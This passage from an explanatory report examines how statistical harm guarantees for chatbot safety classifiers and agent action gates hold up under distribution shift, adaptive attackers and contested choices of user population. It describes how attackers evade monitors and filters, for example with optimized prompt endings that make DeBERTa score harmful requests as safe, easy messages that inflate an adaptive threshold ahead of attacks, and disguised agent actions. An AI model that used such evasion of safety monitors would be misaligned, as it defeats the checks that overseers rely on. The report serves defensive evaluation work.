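Weighting had almost no effect for three of the four. The embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and with only a few hundred examples the second classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It then rated every test input as extremely unlikely to occur in deployment. All the weights fell to the minimum that Leong had set, and because they were equal, the result was the same as without weighting. The failure is hard to notice because equal weights produce the largest possible effective sample size, which is normally a good sign.

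The method can find differences where none exist. When Leong split harmless prompts at random into two groups, the second classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on new examples.

On public jailbreak prompts, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this fix on the other shifts. Leong also did not measure how large the prediction sets became, so some of the gain may come from sets that contain both "safe" and "harmful". The experiments changed the proportion of harmful prompts as well as their wording, so even perfect weights for input shift would not have guaranteed coverage.

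Compressing inputs into fewer features makes the weights easier to estimate, but it also makes it more likely that inputs with the same features lead to harm at a different rate in deployment than in testing. For example, a developer who weights only by topic would miss the new jailbreak in the chemistry questions.

### Bounds for a small but unknown shift

A developer who can't say which inputs have become more common may still be able to argue that the overall change is small. One measure of change is the total variation distance, d_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If d_TV is the distance between test and deployment, taking inputs and outcomes together, then

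R_P ≤ R_Q + d_TV

This covers outcome shift as well as input shift. But a distance of 0.01% is enough to invalidate a guarantee of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, and a single new kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs creates that distance.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a related result for conformal prediction. Let Z be the sequence of n test examples followed by one deployment example, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after test example i and the deployment example trade places. The developer fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each test example in advance. Then

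loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i × d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ w_i)

The theorem holds however the data are generated, but it is useful only if the distances are small. When examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the two examples' distributions.

The weights let the developer rely more on recent data. Suppose traffic drifts by 0.1 percentage points a day and the developer has a year of logs. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to about 37 percentage points under the formula. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day after it, coverage could fall by at most about 2 points. But the effective sample size falls from 365 days of conversations to about 19. That may be acceptable for a 90% coverage target, but it makes rare harms much harder to certify.

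Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that depends only on changes in the model's errors. A new topic that the model handles as well as the old ones would not weaken the guarantee. But the developer would need labelled examples from deployment to show that a particular change is harmless in this way.

Another approach is to prepare for the worst population within a stated distance of the test. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, raise the conformal threshold just enough to preserve coverage for every such population. One of their measures of distance is half the average of (w − 1)² over the test population, where w again compares deployment with the test. If this is at most ρ, the same algebra limits the harm rate:

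R_P ≤ R_Q + √(2ρ × R_Q × (1 − R_Q))

The square root makes the bound very sensitive when harms are rare. With ρ = 0.01, which means the weights typically differ from 1 by about 14%, a certified rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 15 in 10,000.

Here is what a developer would need in order to promise fewer than 1 in 10,000 in deployment, at 95% confidence, under different assumptions:

| Assumption about deployment | Rate to certify in the test | Clean trials needed |
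|---|---|---|
| Same population as the test | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| d_TV at most 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 |
| No input over 100 times as common, h unchanged | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| ρ at most 0.01 | about 1 in 2 million | about 6 million |
| d_TV at most 0.01% | 0 | impossible |

The hard part is justifying ρ, the assumed size of the shift. Cauchois and colleagues describe their method for estimating plausible values as heuristic. They also cite an image recognition experiment in which researchers built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and error rates still rose by 50% to 100%. Attackers have no reason to keep their inputs close to the tested ones, and the rise in encoded requests corresponds to a ρ of about 2,000.

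### Subgroups and single inputs

Another way to protect against changes in the mix of users is to guarantee the result for every group, however the groups combine. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show how demanding this is. They ask for coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, whatever the distribution. An overall coverage of 1 − αδ is enough, for the same reason that a limit on a mixture's harm rate loosely limits the rate in each part. To get 95% coverage this way in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, the overall coverage must be 99.5%.

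Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. As δ approaches zero, the requirement becomes a guarantee for every input, which earlier results show is impossible in any useful form. When inputs vary continuously, a method with that guarantee would have to give prediction intervals of infinite average length.

Yes/no outcomes such as harm have a similar limit. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that uncertainty about the probability of an outcome at each input can't shrink to zero if the number of distinct inputs that matter is much larger than n², where n is the number of examples, because almost no input then occurs twice. For 30,000 test prompts, n² is 900 million, and free text allows far more prompts than that. A developer who wants to make claims about individual prompts must therefore assume that similar prompts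 carry similar risks, which is clearly not true of jailbreaks.

Guarantees are still possible for a limited list of groups. Barber and colleagues give a method for groups chosen from a restricted family, such as patients similar to a given patient. The developer of an AI service could name the groups before the test, for example medical users or speakers of a certain language.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples it takes to certify gates, which let a model act only when its answer seems reliable enough. Suppose a gate's true error rate is 5% and the developer wants an 80% chance of certifying that it is below 10%. Certifying the gate for one group takes 179 examples that pass the gate. Certifying it for fifty groups takes 450 per group, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups requires 13,407 examples, because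 9% is harder to distinguish from 10%.

### Tests on changed data

Priye and colleagues also tested what happens to a certified gate when traffic changes. In their example, a model sorts requests to a digital assistant, and the gate should be correct on at least 90% of the requests it serves. They first created a class shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. They then created an outcome shift by turning a fraction of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs.

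| Change | Correction | Correct when served | Share of requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% outcome shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% outcome shift | New labels | – | 0% |

Without correction, the gate was right only 75.3% of the time after the class shift. Exact weights fixed this, but the gate then served less than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it served more requests but missed the target.

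Weighting can't repair the outcome shift because the inputs are as common as before, so every weight is 1. Collecting new labels from deployment worked for the smaller shift but meant refusing almost half of the traffic. For the larger shift, no version of the gate passed, so it served nothing.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a more drastic failure. Li calibrated six language models to classify network traffic from one dataset, with a 90% coverage target, and tested them on traffic from another. Li then swapped the datasets and repeated the test, for a total of 12 combinations of model and shift. Coverage was zero in all 12, meaning that none of the 2,000 prediction sets in each test contained the true label.

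On unfamiliar traffic, two of the models still picked the right label 77% to 78% of the time, but their coverage collapsed. They had been almost certain on the familiar traffic, so calibration set a very high threshold. They were less confident on the unfamiliar traffic even when they were right, so the true label often fell below that threshold. In another test, the highest probability a model gave to any true label was 0.866, and the threshold was 0.988.

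An operator could have noticed this failure without knowing the true labels, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which should be rare when calibration works. A system that refers inputs with empty sets to a person would have referred almost every input. But in the combination with the fewest empty sets, about 4% of inputs received a set with a label in it, and the label was always wrong. Li tested only the first step of a two-step agent in this way, so the result doesn't show how the certificate for the whole agent would behave.

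Deliberate rewording also lowers the accuracy of classifiers trained only on plain prompts. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, trained a small model to sort plain prompts into "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 0.785 on other plain prompts and 0.591 on adversarial rewrites. Nobody had tailored the rewrites to this classifier, so an attacker who did so could probably lower its accuracy further.

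### Recalibrating during deployment

If a developer can't predict the shift, it could adjust the threshold as errors come in. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduces a simple rule. Let α be the target error rate, α_t the rate that the method currently aims for, and err_t equal to 1 if the latest set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. Then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

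where γ is the step size. An error lowers α_t, which makes the next sets larger, and every success raises it slightly. Over a long enough period, the share of errors approaches α for any sequence of inputs whatsoever. This is a remarkably strong result, but it concerns only the average over time.

An attacker could exploit that by sending many easy messages before the attacks. If α = 10% and γ = 0.005, each success raises α_t by 0.0005, so 1,000 easy messages in a row would raise it from 0.1 to 0.6. Each error lowers it by 0.0045, so the next 111 messages could all be successful attacks before α_t returned to 0.1. The error rate over the whole sequence would still be 111 in 1,111, or about the promised 10%.

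The rule also works badly for rare harms. If the target is 1 in 10,000, it takes 9,999 successes to offset one error. If the method starts at the target and uses the same γ, a single error would make it include every possible label for about the next 9,800 messages. If people review all such messages, an attacker could overwhelm them by deliberately causing an occasional error.

Shrinking γ over time reduces these swings. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a suitable schedule preserves the long-run guarantee and lets the threshold settle if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But smaller steps slow the response to a new attack.

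Guarantees over shorter periods need further assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error in local coverage if a small change in α_t changes coverage only slightly. Ordinary traffic may well satisfy this assumption. Attackers who find the threshold can violate it by sending many messages that fall just on the permitted side, so that a tiny change in the threshold changes coverage a lot.

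Another obstacle is that the rule needs to know after every message whether the set was right. Few services have someone to check each message for harm. Skalse and colleagues therefore let the system either answer or ask for the true label, but never both. For T messages and M candidate thresholds, a setting β guarantees an expected coverage of at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

and the system asks for a label on an average fraction 1/T^(1/3) of messages. In an experiment with 6,404 adversarial prompts, that meant about 5% of them. With 32 thresholds, the second term is about 25 percentage points, so β = 95% guarantees only about 70%. For a million messages it falls to 4.7 points. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the system would need about 100 trillion messages.

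### Detecting a shift

Monitoring only alerts the developer when to stop relying on the guarantee; it doesn't keep the guarantee true. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In each of 800 simulated runs, the prompts changed suddenly from harmless to mostly harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but in 106 of them it also gave a false alarm, either before the change or on a matching stream without one. With the 100-score window, a correct alarm came on average about 40 messages after the change.

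Real attacks rarely replace all the traffic. In simulations that mixed attacks into harmless traffic, this monitor detected them 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over a longer period could detect attacks at 4% of the traffic, but it took about 930 messages. About 37 attacks would have arrived by then, and if a fifth of them worked, about seven would have caused harm. Leong did not test shares below 4%, and a public service might face 1% or less.

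Lowering the alarm threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms, and harmless traffic already causes many. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic should reduce that rate, but the developer would again have to know what representative traffic looks like.

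Outcome shifts are even harder to detect, because the inputs and scores can look normal while the results get worse. A monitor needs labels to detect the change. When Priye and colleagues gave a monitor labels for 5% of the traffic, it detected a 2.5% outcome shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### Attackers who react to the correction

Most of these methods assume that the shift happens for reasons unrelated to the correction. The guarantee from Skalse and colleagues, for example, holds even if an attacker knows the classifier, the algorithm and the target coverage, but only if the attacker fixes the whole sequence of messages in advance. It doesn't cover someone who sends a message, sees that it was blocked and rewrites it.

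Attackers can also target the monitor. Leong collected 22 prompts with endings optimized to make DeBERTa rate harmful requests as safe. DeBERTa scored these prompts much like harmless ones, so the monitor tracking its scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The same prompts were not designed to fool Llama Guard and raised its scores, and a monitor tracking Llama Guard caught the attack in 14 of 40 runs.

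One option is to add a second classifier and look for inputs on which the two disagree. In a separate test, Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 attacks that DeBERTa had passed. But when an attacker with full access to two related classifiers optimized prompts against both at once, both rated the prompt safe in 11 of 20 cases. A second classifier therefore helps most while attackers don't know about it or can't test against it.

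*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as payments and emails. A conformal certificate can limit the share of forbidden actions that such a gate misses, if the forbidden actions in testing and deployment are exchangeable. An attacker who disguises actions breaks that condition. Ray allows for disguises of limited strength by adding a safety margin, which makes the gate block more legitimate actions too. A certified gate may even be one that blocks everything. Even without an attack on the gate, blocking changes the inputs that come next.

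Ray also proves that once blocking affects what the agent proposes next, neither test scores nor records of the agent running without the gate are in general enough to determine how well the gate will balance safety against usefulness. The paper's experiments therefore include reruns of the complete agent with the gate in place. A developer could test a chatbot's filter the same way, with attackers who see each refusal and try again. The developer would have to repeat the test after every recalibration, because a new threshold changes which refusals the attackers see.

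## Who decides which users and uses a guarantee must cover?

Correcting for a mismatch requires specifying the deployment population that the guarantee should describe. That population may be obvious for a tool with one narrow use, but somebody has to choose it for a general chatbot, and the choice can favor some users over others.

Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's rate of harmful conversations with adults from 10 to 8 per 100,000 but raises the rate with users under 18 from 20 to 40. If minors account for 5% of conversations, the overall rate falls from 10.5 to 9.6. Over 100 million conversations, adults have 1,900 fewer harmful conversations and minors have 1,000 more. The update therefore makes it easier to meet a guarantee about the overall rate but harder to meet one about the rate for minors.

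### One person belongs to many groups

Statistics alone can't make this choice. Imagine a 16-year-old who asks a chatbot, in Welsh, how many sleeping tablets are safe. The developer might have measured these harm rates:

- 1 in 10,000 for all conversations
- 1 in 2,000 for conversations with minors
- 1 in 1,000 for questions about medicines
- 1 in 300 for conversations in Welsh

This conversation belongs to all four groups, and all four rates may be correct. Its chance of going wrong seems to depend on which group we choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it affects most of the informative theories of probability, not only the theory that defines probability as a frequency.

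The narrowest group here, Welsh-speaking 16-year-olds with questions about sleeping tablets, may contain only one conversation. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the same trade-off in life insurance. If an insurer groups a customer only with people identical to her, the group is empty, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to do that.

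Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is smaller for predictions about many people at once. Suppose two evaluators have each built a model that predicts the harm rate of any conversation, and both models match the data for every group checked so far. If the models' predictions differ for a large share of conversations, the evaluators can test those conversations as a new group. Say one model predicts a failure in 1 in 1,000 of them and the other in 1 in 100. In 500 fresh conversations from this group, the second model predicts about five failures, and if it were right, the chance of seeing one or none would be only 4%. At least one model must be wrong about the group, and the test gives its builder the data to correct it. Two well-supported models therefore can't keep giving different predictions for many people, although their predictions for one person can still differ.

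This method improves the estimate of h(x), the chance of harm for each input, but it doesn't determine P, the weight each input should have in the guarantee. Two evaluators could agree on every value of h and still disagree about a release if one wants to minimize the total number of harms and the other wants to protect children.

### What an average tells one user

Zhao argues that a reliability claim should be about a specified population of users, such as one company's customers, rather than a single person. One reason is that different users bring different mixes of tasks, as in the GPT-4o example from the first section. But even users with the same tasks can see different failure rates, because they phrase their requests differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts without changing their meaning shifted one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage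 points.

An operational profile that lists "billing question" as a single entry hides this variation. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution, K_u(x | d), which gives the frequency with which user population u expresses task d as the input x. If P_u(d) is the frequency of the task, the failure rate for that population is

the sum, over all tasks d and inputs x, of P_u(d) × K_u(x | d) × h_u(x)

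The failure probability h_u also depends on the users, because their requirements can differ. A brief answer about a drug dose might be adequate for a pharmacist but dangerous for a parent. Zhao points out that the people recruited to judge the outputs may not share the standards of the people who receive them, so an assessment should describe both groups.

Narrower claims need more data relative to the size of the group. In Zhao's hypothetical example, the billing chatbot from the first section has an estimated serious failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%, so it misses the 2.5% standard even though the estimate is below it. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,450 conversations to pass, and a small customer group might take years to produce them.

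Regulators and developers also have good reasons to want an average over everyone. The expected number of harms is the number of conversations multiplied by the average rate, and a health ministry needs that total to plan for extra emergency admissions. A developer releasing one model to all users has to make a single decision, and can't make it from a list of 200 group rates alone. These needs are compatible with Zhao's argument, which shows only that individual users and business customers are asking a different question.

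Group rates can serve both purposes, however, because anyone who knows each group's share of traffic can calculate the average from them. The main argument against reporting by group is therefore that it requires more testing.

### Groups that an average can hide

The smaller a group is, the less a limit on the overall harm rate protects it. Suppose a developer guarantees that its chatbot harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 users in a week. The table shows the highest harm rate this guarantee would allow within each of three groups. The share of users in crisis is OpenAI's estimate of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the other two shares are assumptions.

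| Group | Share of users | Highest harm rate allowed | Random users needed to find 299 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 5% | 0.2% | about 6,000 |
| People in crisis | 0.15% | 6.7% | about 200,000 |
| Speakers of one minority language | 0.1% | 10% | 299,000 |

The last column uses 299 because observing that many independent users without a harm is enough to certify a rate below 1 in 100. A developer who could identify a group's members would need to follow only 299 of them, far fewer users than a random sample would require. But each group is hard to sample for its own reason.

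Developers often don't know which users are minors, and the scoring rule may also have to change for them. Advice about fasting might be acceptable for an adult and harmful for a 13-year-old. If the judge applies the adult rule to everyone, the measured rate of harmful responses to minors will be too low, even when the sample contains the right number of them.

A judge model that grades English well may miss a threat or a dangerous instruction in a minority language such as Welsh. The developer can get more test prompts by translating English ones, but these represent the questions that English speakers ask.

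Being in crisis is temporary, and people don't always mention it. A sample chosen by explicit signs of crisis leaves out users who ask about pills without explaining why. The model may do worst with these users because they give it the fewest cues.

A developer can't certify every possible group. Ten yes/no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 299 times would take about 306,000 trials. A guarantee for the worst stratum removes the need to weigh the groups against one another, but someone still has to decide which groups count as strata.

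### Populations named in law and standards

The European Union's AI Act defines two populations of uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the "intended purpose" of a system is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems.

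The provider writes the first definition of which users and uses the guarantee covers, and it can make its product look safer by defining them narrowly. Suppose 90% of conversations follow a chatbot's terms of use and have a harm rate of 2 per 100,000, while the other 10% break the terms and have a rate of 100 per 100,000. The overall rate is 11.8 per 100,000. If the guarantee covers only permitted uses, the reported rate falls to 2, although nothing has changed for the people using the chatbot.

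The law limits this in two ways. Sales material and public statements, as well as the manual, count toward the intended purpose, so a provider that advertises homework help can't easily claim that its system isn't meant for schoolchildren. Providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Misuse in this sense covers much more than attacks. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's terms forbid using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That person isn't trying to make the model fail, so the requests are natural traffic by this report's definition, though they fall outside the intended purpose. Under the Act, the customer could become the provider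 of a high-risk system, so the duty to test for such a use may move to a company that doesn't know it has that duty.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A probability has to be calculated over a population in which each use has a frequency, but the Act's definitions of purpose and misuse only list uses. The testing rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page come closer to describing a population. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 10 adds that test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the purpose. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold or requires the provider to publish how often each use occurs.

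The European Union postponed these testing rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July. They will apply from December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The same regulation created a stricter rule that has applied since December 2, 2026. It bans the sale of AI systems whose purpose is to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and whose safeguards are inadequate. Providers have to account for users who get around the safeguards without making significant technical changes to the system. This defines a population of attackers with a limit on their effort but not on their number. The law requires safeguards that "reliably prevent"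 the output, and the recitals accept a sufficient reduction in its likelihood, but neither gives a rate.

To report results by group, developers need to know who belongs to each group, but European Union law gives special protection to data about health and ethnic origin. The EU now lets providers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct serious bias, if synthetic or anonymized data wouldn't be enough and the provider deletes the data afterward. Providers of systems that aren't high-risk are allowed to do this but aren't required to.

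General-purpose models have a separate code of practice. In the July 2025 version of its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks such as help with biological weapons. Their tests should match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, but they may state the estimate qualitatively, without giving an attack share or number of attempts. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, although a developer can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

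Engineers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain. It is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Zhao notes that a reliability estimate also needs the probability of each condition within the domain. For example, the same domain that includes heavy rain can cover both a city where it rains on 10 days a year and one where it rains on 200.

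| Rule | Population it names | Who defines it | Frequencies required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Uses described by the provider | Provider | No, but test data must be representative | Definition applies; high-risk testing rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable uses outside that purpose | The law in general terms, the provider in detail | No | As above |
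| Ban on abusive sexual images | Users, including some who get round safeguards | The law | No | Applies since December 2 |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Realistic misusers | Developer | No | Voluntary |
| Operational design domain | Driving conditions | Manufacturer | No | Engineering concept |

A vehicle can also help enforce its domain. If it detects snow or leaves the mapped area, it can hand over control or stop, which helps the maker keep real use within the population the guarantee covers. A chatbot's terms of use don't change what users send if nobody enforces them. The chatbot can refuse questions outside its domain, but it has to recognize them from text that users may disguise.

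### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that requires the argument to be about "a given application in a given environment". For deliberate misuse, the environment includes the attackers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could assume a population of attackers and use it to turn red-team results into an estimate of real harm.

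Their hypothetical attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work toward a large-scale harm. The method has four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help such a person would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get the model to fulfill the requests, and the developer records how many they manage and how long it takes. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add.
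3. The developer combines these records into E, the extra time that an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.
4. A model of the attackers converts the extra time into expected harm per year.

The last step uses the formula

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The safeguards change only p. If an attacker needs s days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, reaching it with the protected model takes s + E days. The developer calculates R for the protected model and for a world without the model, and the difference is the harm the release would add.

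A made-up example shows how much depends on f. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year and each successful one kills 100 people. An attacker who invests the required time has a 20% chance of success, and one who invests less has none. The required time is 240 days without the model, 60 days with an unprotected model, and 120 days with a protected one, because the red team found that the safeguards add 60 days.

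| | Impatient attackers | Patient attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Would invest at least 60 days | 10% | 10% |
| Would invest at least 120 days | 2% | 9% |
| Would invest at least 240 days | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths a year, no model | 10 | 10 |
| Expected deaths a year, unprotected model | 100 | 100 |
| Expected deaths a year, protected model | 20 | 90 |
| **Deaths added by the protected model** | **10** | **80** |

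The red-team result is the same in both columns. If the developer's limit is 25 added deaths a year, whether it can release the model depends only on the assumption about patience.

Most of the other inputs are judgments as well. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without the model. They also estimate how much an unprotected model would help, using tests of its dangerous capabilities. The red team supplies only the time needed to get past the safeguards, and even that depends on which requests the experts chose and how they allowed for illegal tactics the red team couldn't try.

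The method improves on an attack success rate by making the assumed attackers explicit, so a critic can change one number and recalculate. It also requires only that the red team be at least as capable as the novices on average, with equal or better resources and strong incentives, so that its times are, if anything, too short. That is easier to defend than assuming red-teamers and attackers are exchangeable, although a working jailbreak that spreads after release could give novices an expert's skill without any effort. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release and give the developer a month to respond. In their simulation, expected harm took three months to exceed the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, but that figure also depends on assumed inputs.

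They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies with false alarms. The argument also leaves out harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because a response that takes a month would come too late. It covers only novices, based on an expert judgment that the model adds no serious risk through anyone else. An evaluator worried about organized groups would have to start with a different population.

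### The case for each possible chooser

The developer knows the most. It has the logs, it can test before release, and it can fix what it finds. But it also gains from a good result, and it can get one by luck if it can choose among several populations after testing. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 in each of ten candidate populations, and the developer runs 29,956 independent trials in each. Each test has a 5% chance of finding no harm, but the chance that at least one of the ten tests finds none is 40%. The developer could then publish a certificate for that population and leave out the other nine. If the true rates differ, the developer can get a better result without luck by choosing the population with the lowest rate.

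A regulator could demand the same populations from every developer, which would make their results comparable. It can also act for people who never use the system, such as the victims of a weapon or of faked images, whose interests may have no weight in a survey of users or a sales contract. A regulator's lack of logs is less of an obstacle than it was, because the European Union has given its AI Office the power to make the companies it supervises keep data and give access to their systems, and to appoint independent experts. But one standard population would not suit either a coding agent or a companion chatbot well, and rules change slowly. Developers would also tune their models to any population that stayed fixed for long.

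The customer knows its own use best. A hospital can count how many of its questions concern drug doses, and if the developer publishes a rate for each kind of question, the hospital can calculate its own average. But few customers could pay for 30,000 tests of their own. The buyer may have different interests from the people who talk to the system. A company that buys a debt-collection chatbot might care more about the money recovered than about distressed debtors.

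An outside evaluator has no product to sell and can apply one method to several developers. But it depends on those developers for access and sometimes for payment, which gives it a reason not to pick a population that would make their systems look unsafe. It also has no special authority to decide which people's harms count most.

These arguments are about different parts of the decision. The developer's logs can help show how often minors use a chatbot, and an outsider can check the answer. Whether minors deserve a separate limit is a question of values, and an elected legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, has a better claim to settle it than a company or a testing laboratory.

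### Fixing the population in advance

Whoever chooses the population can commit to it before anyone sees the results. Kaur compares AI testing with medicine, where early approvals treated a lack of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, regulators came to require trials large enough to support their claims and registered beforehand. Kaur's formulas suit this practice because testers can use them before a test begins to calculate how many trials a claim needs.

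A useful registration would state:

- the source and dates of the inputs, and the traffic left out
- the groups that will have separate results, and their assumed shares
- the trial unit and the number of trials
- the scoring rule and the version of the judge
- the assumed attackers, with their budget, number and patience
- the limit that counts as a pass
- the date or change that ends the guarantee

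The last item follows Zhao, who proposes that each claim have a review date and a list of changes that require a new assessment, such as a new system prompt or a new group of users.

OpenAI's frozen forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that a developer can commit in this way. The AI Act also requires metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance, but it doesn't mention the share of each use. A short addition to the technical standards could cover those shares, and there is time to write it before the rules apply.

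Registration prevents a developer from changing the population after a bad result, but not from choosing a favorable one at the start. It does let critics object before the test, when their objections can't be a reaction to the result. For a release that affects many people, the developer could be required to answer those objections in writing or to add the groups that critics name.

Publishing the population could also let developers train on the registered inputs and attackers study them. To prevent this, the registration can describe how an evaluator will draw the inputs without listing them, and the evaluator can draw them after the developer has frozen the model. The registry would have to include tests that a developer abandoned or never reported. Otherwise a developer could register ten populations, publish the one clean result, and have the same 40% chance of a false certificate as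 before.
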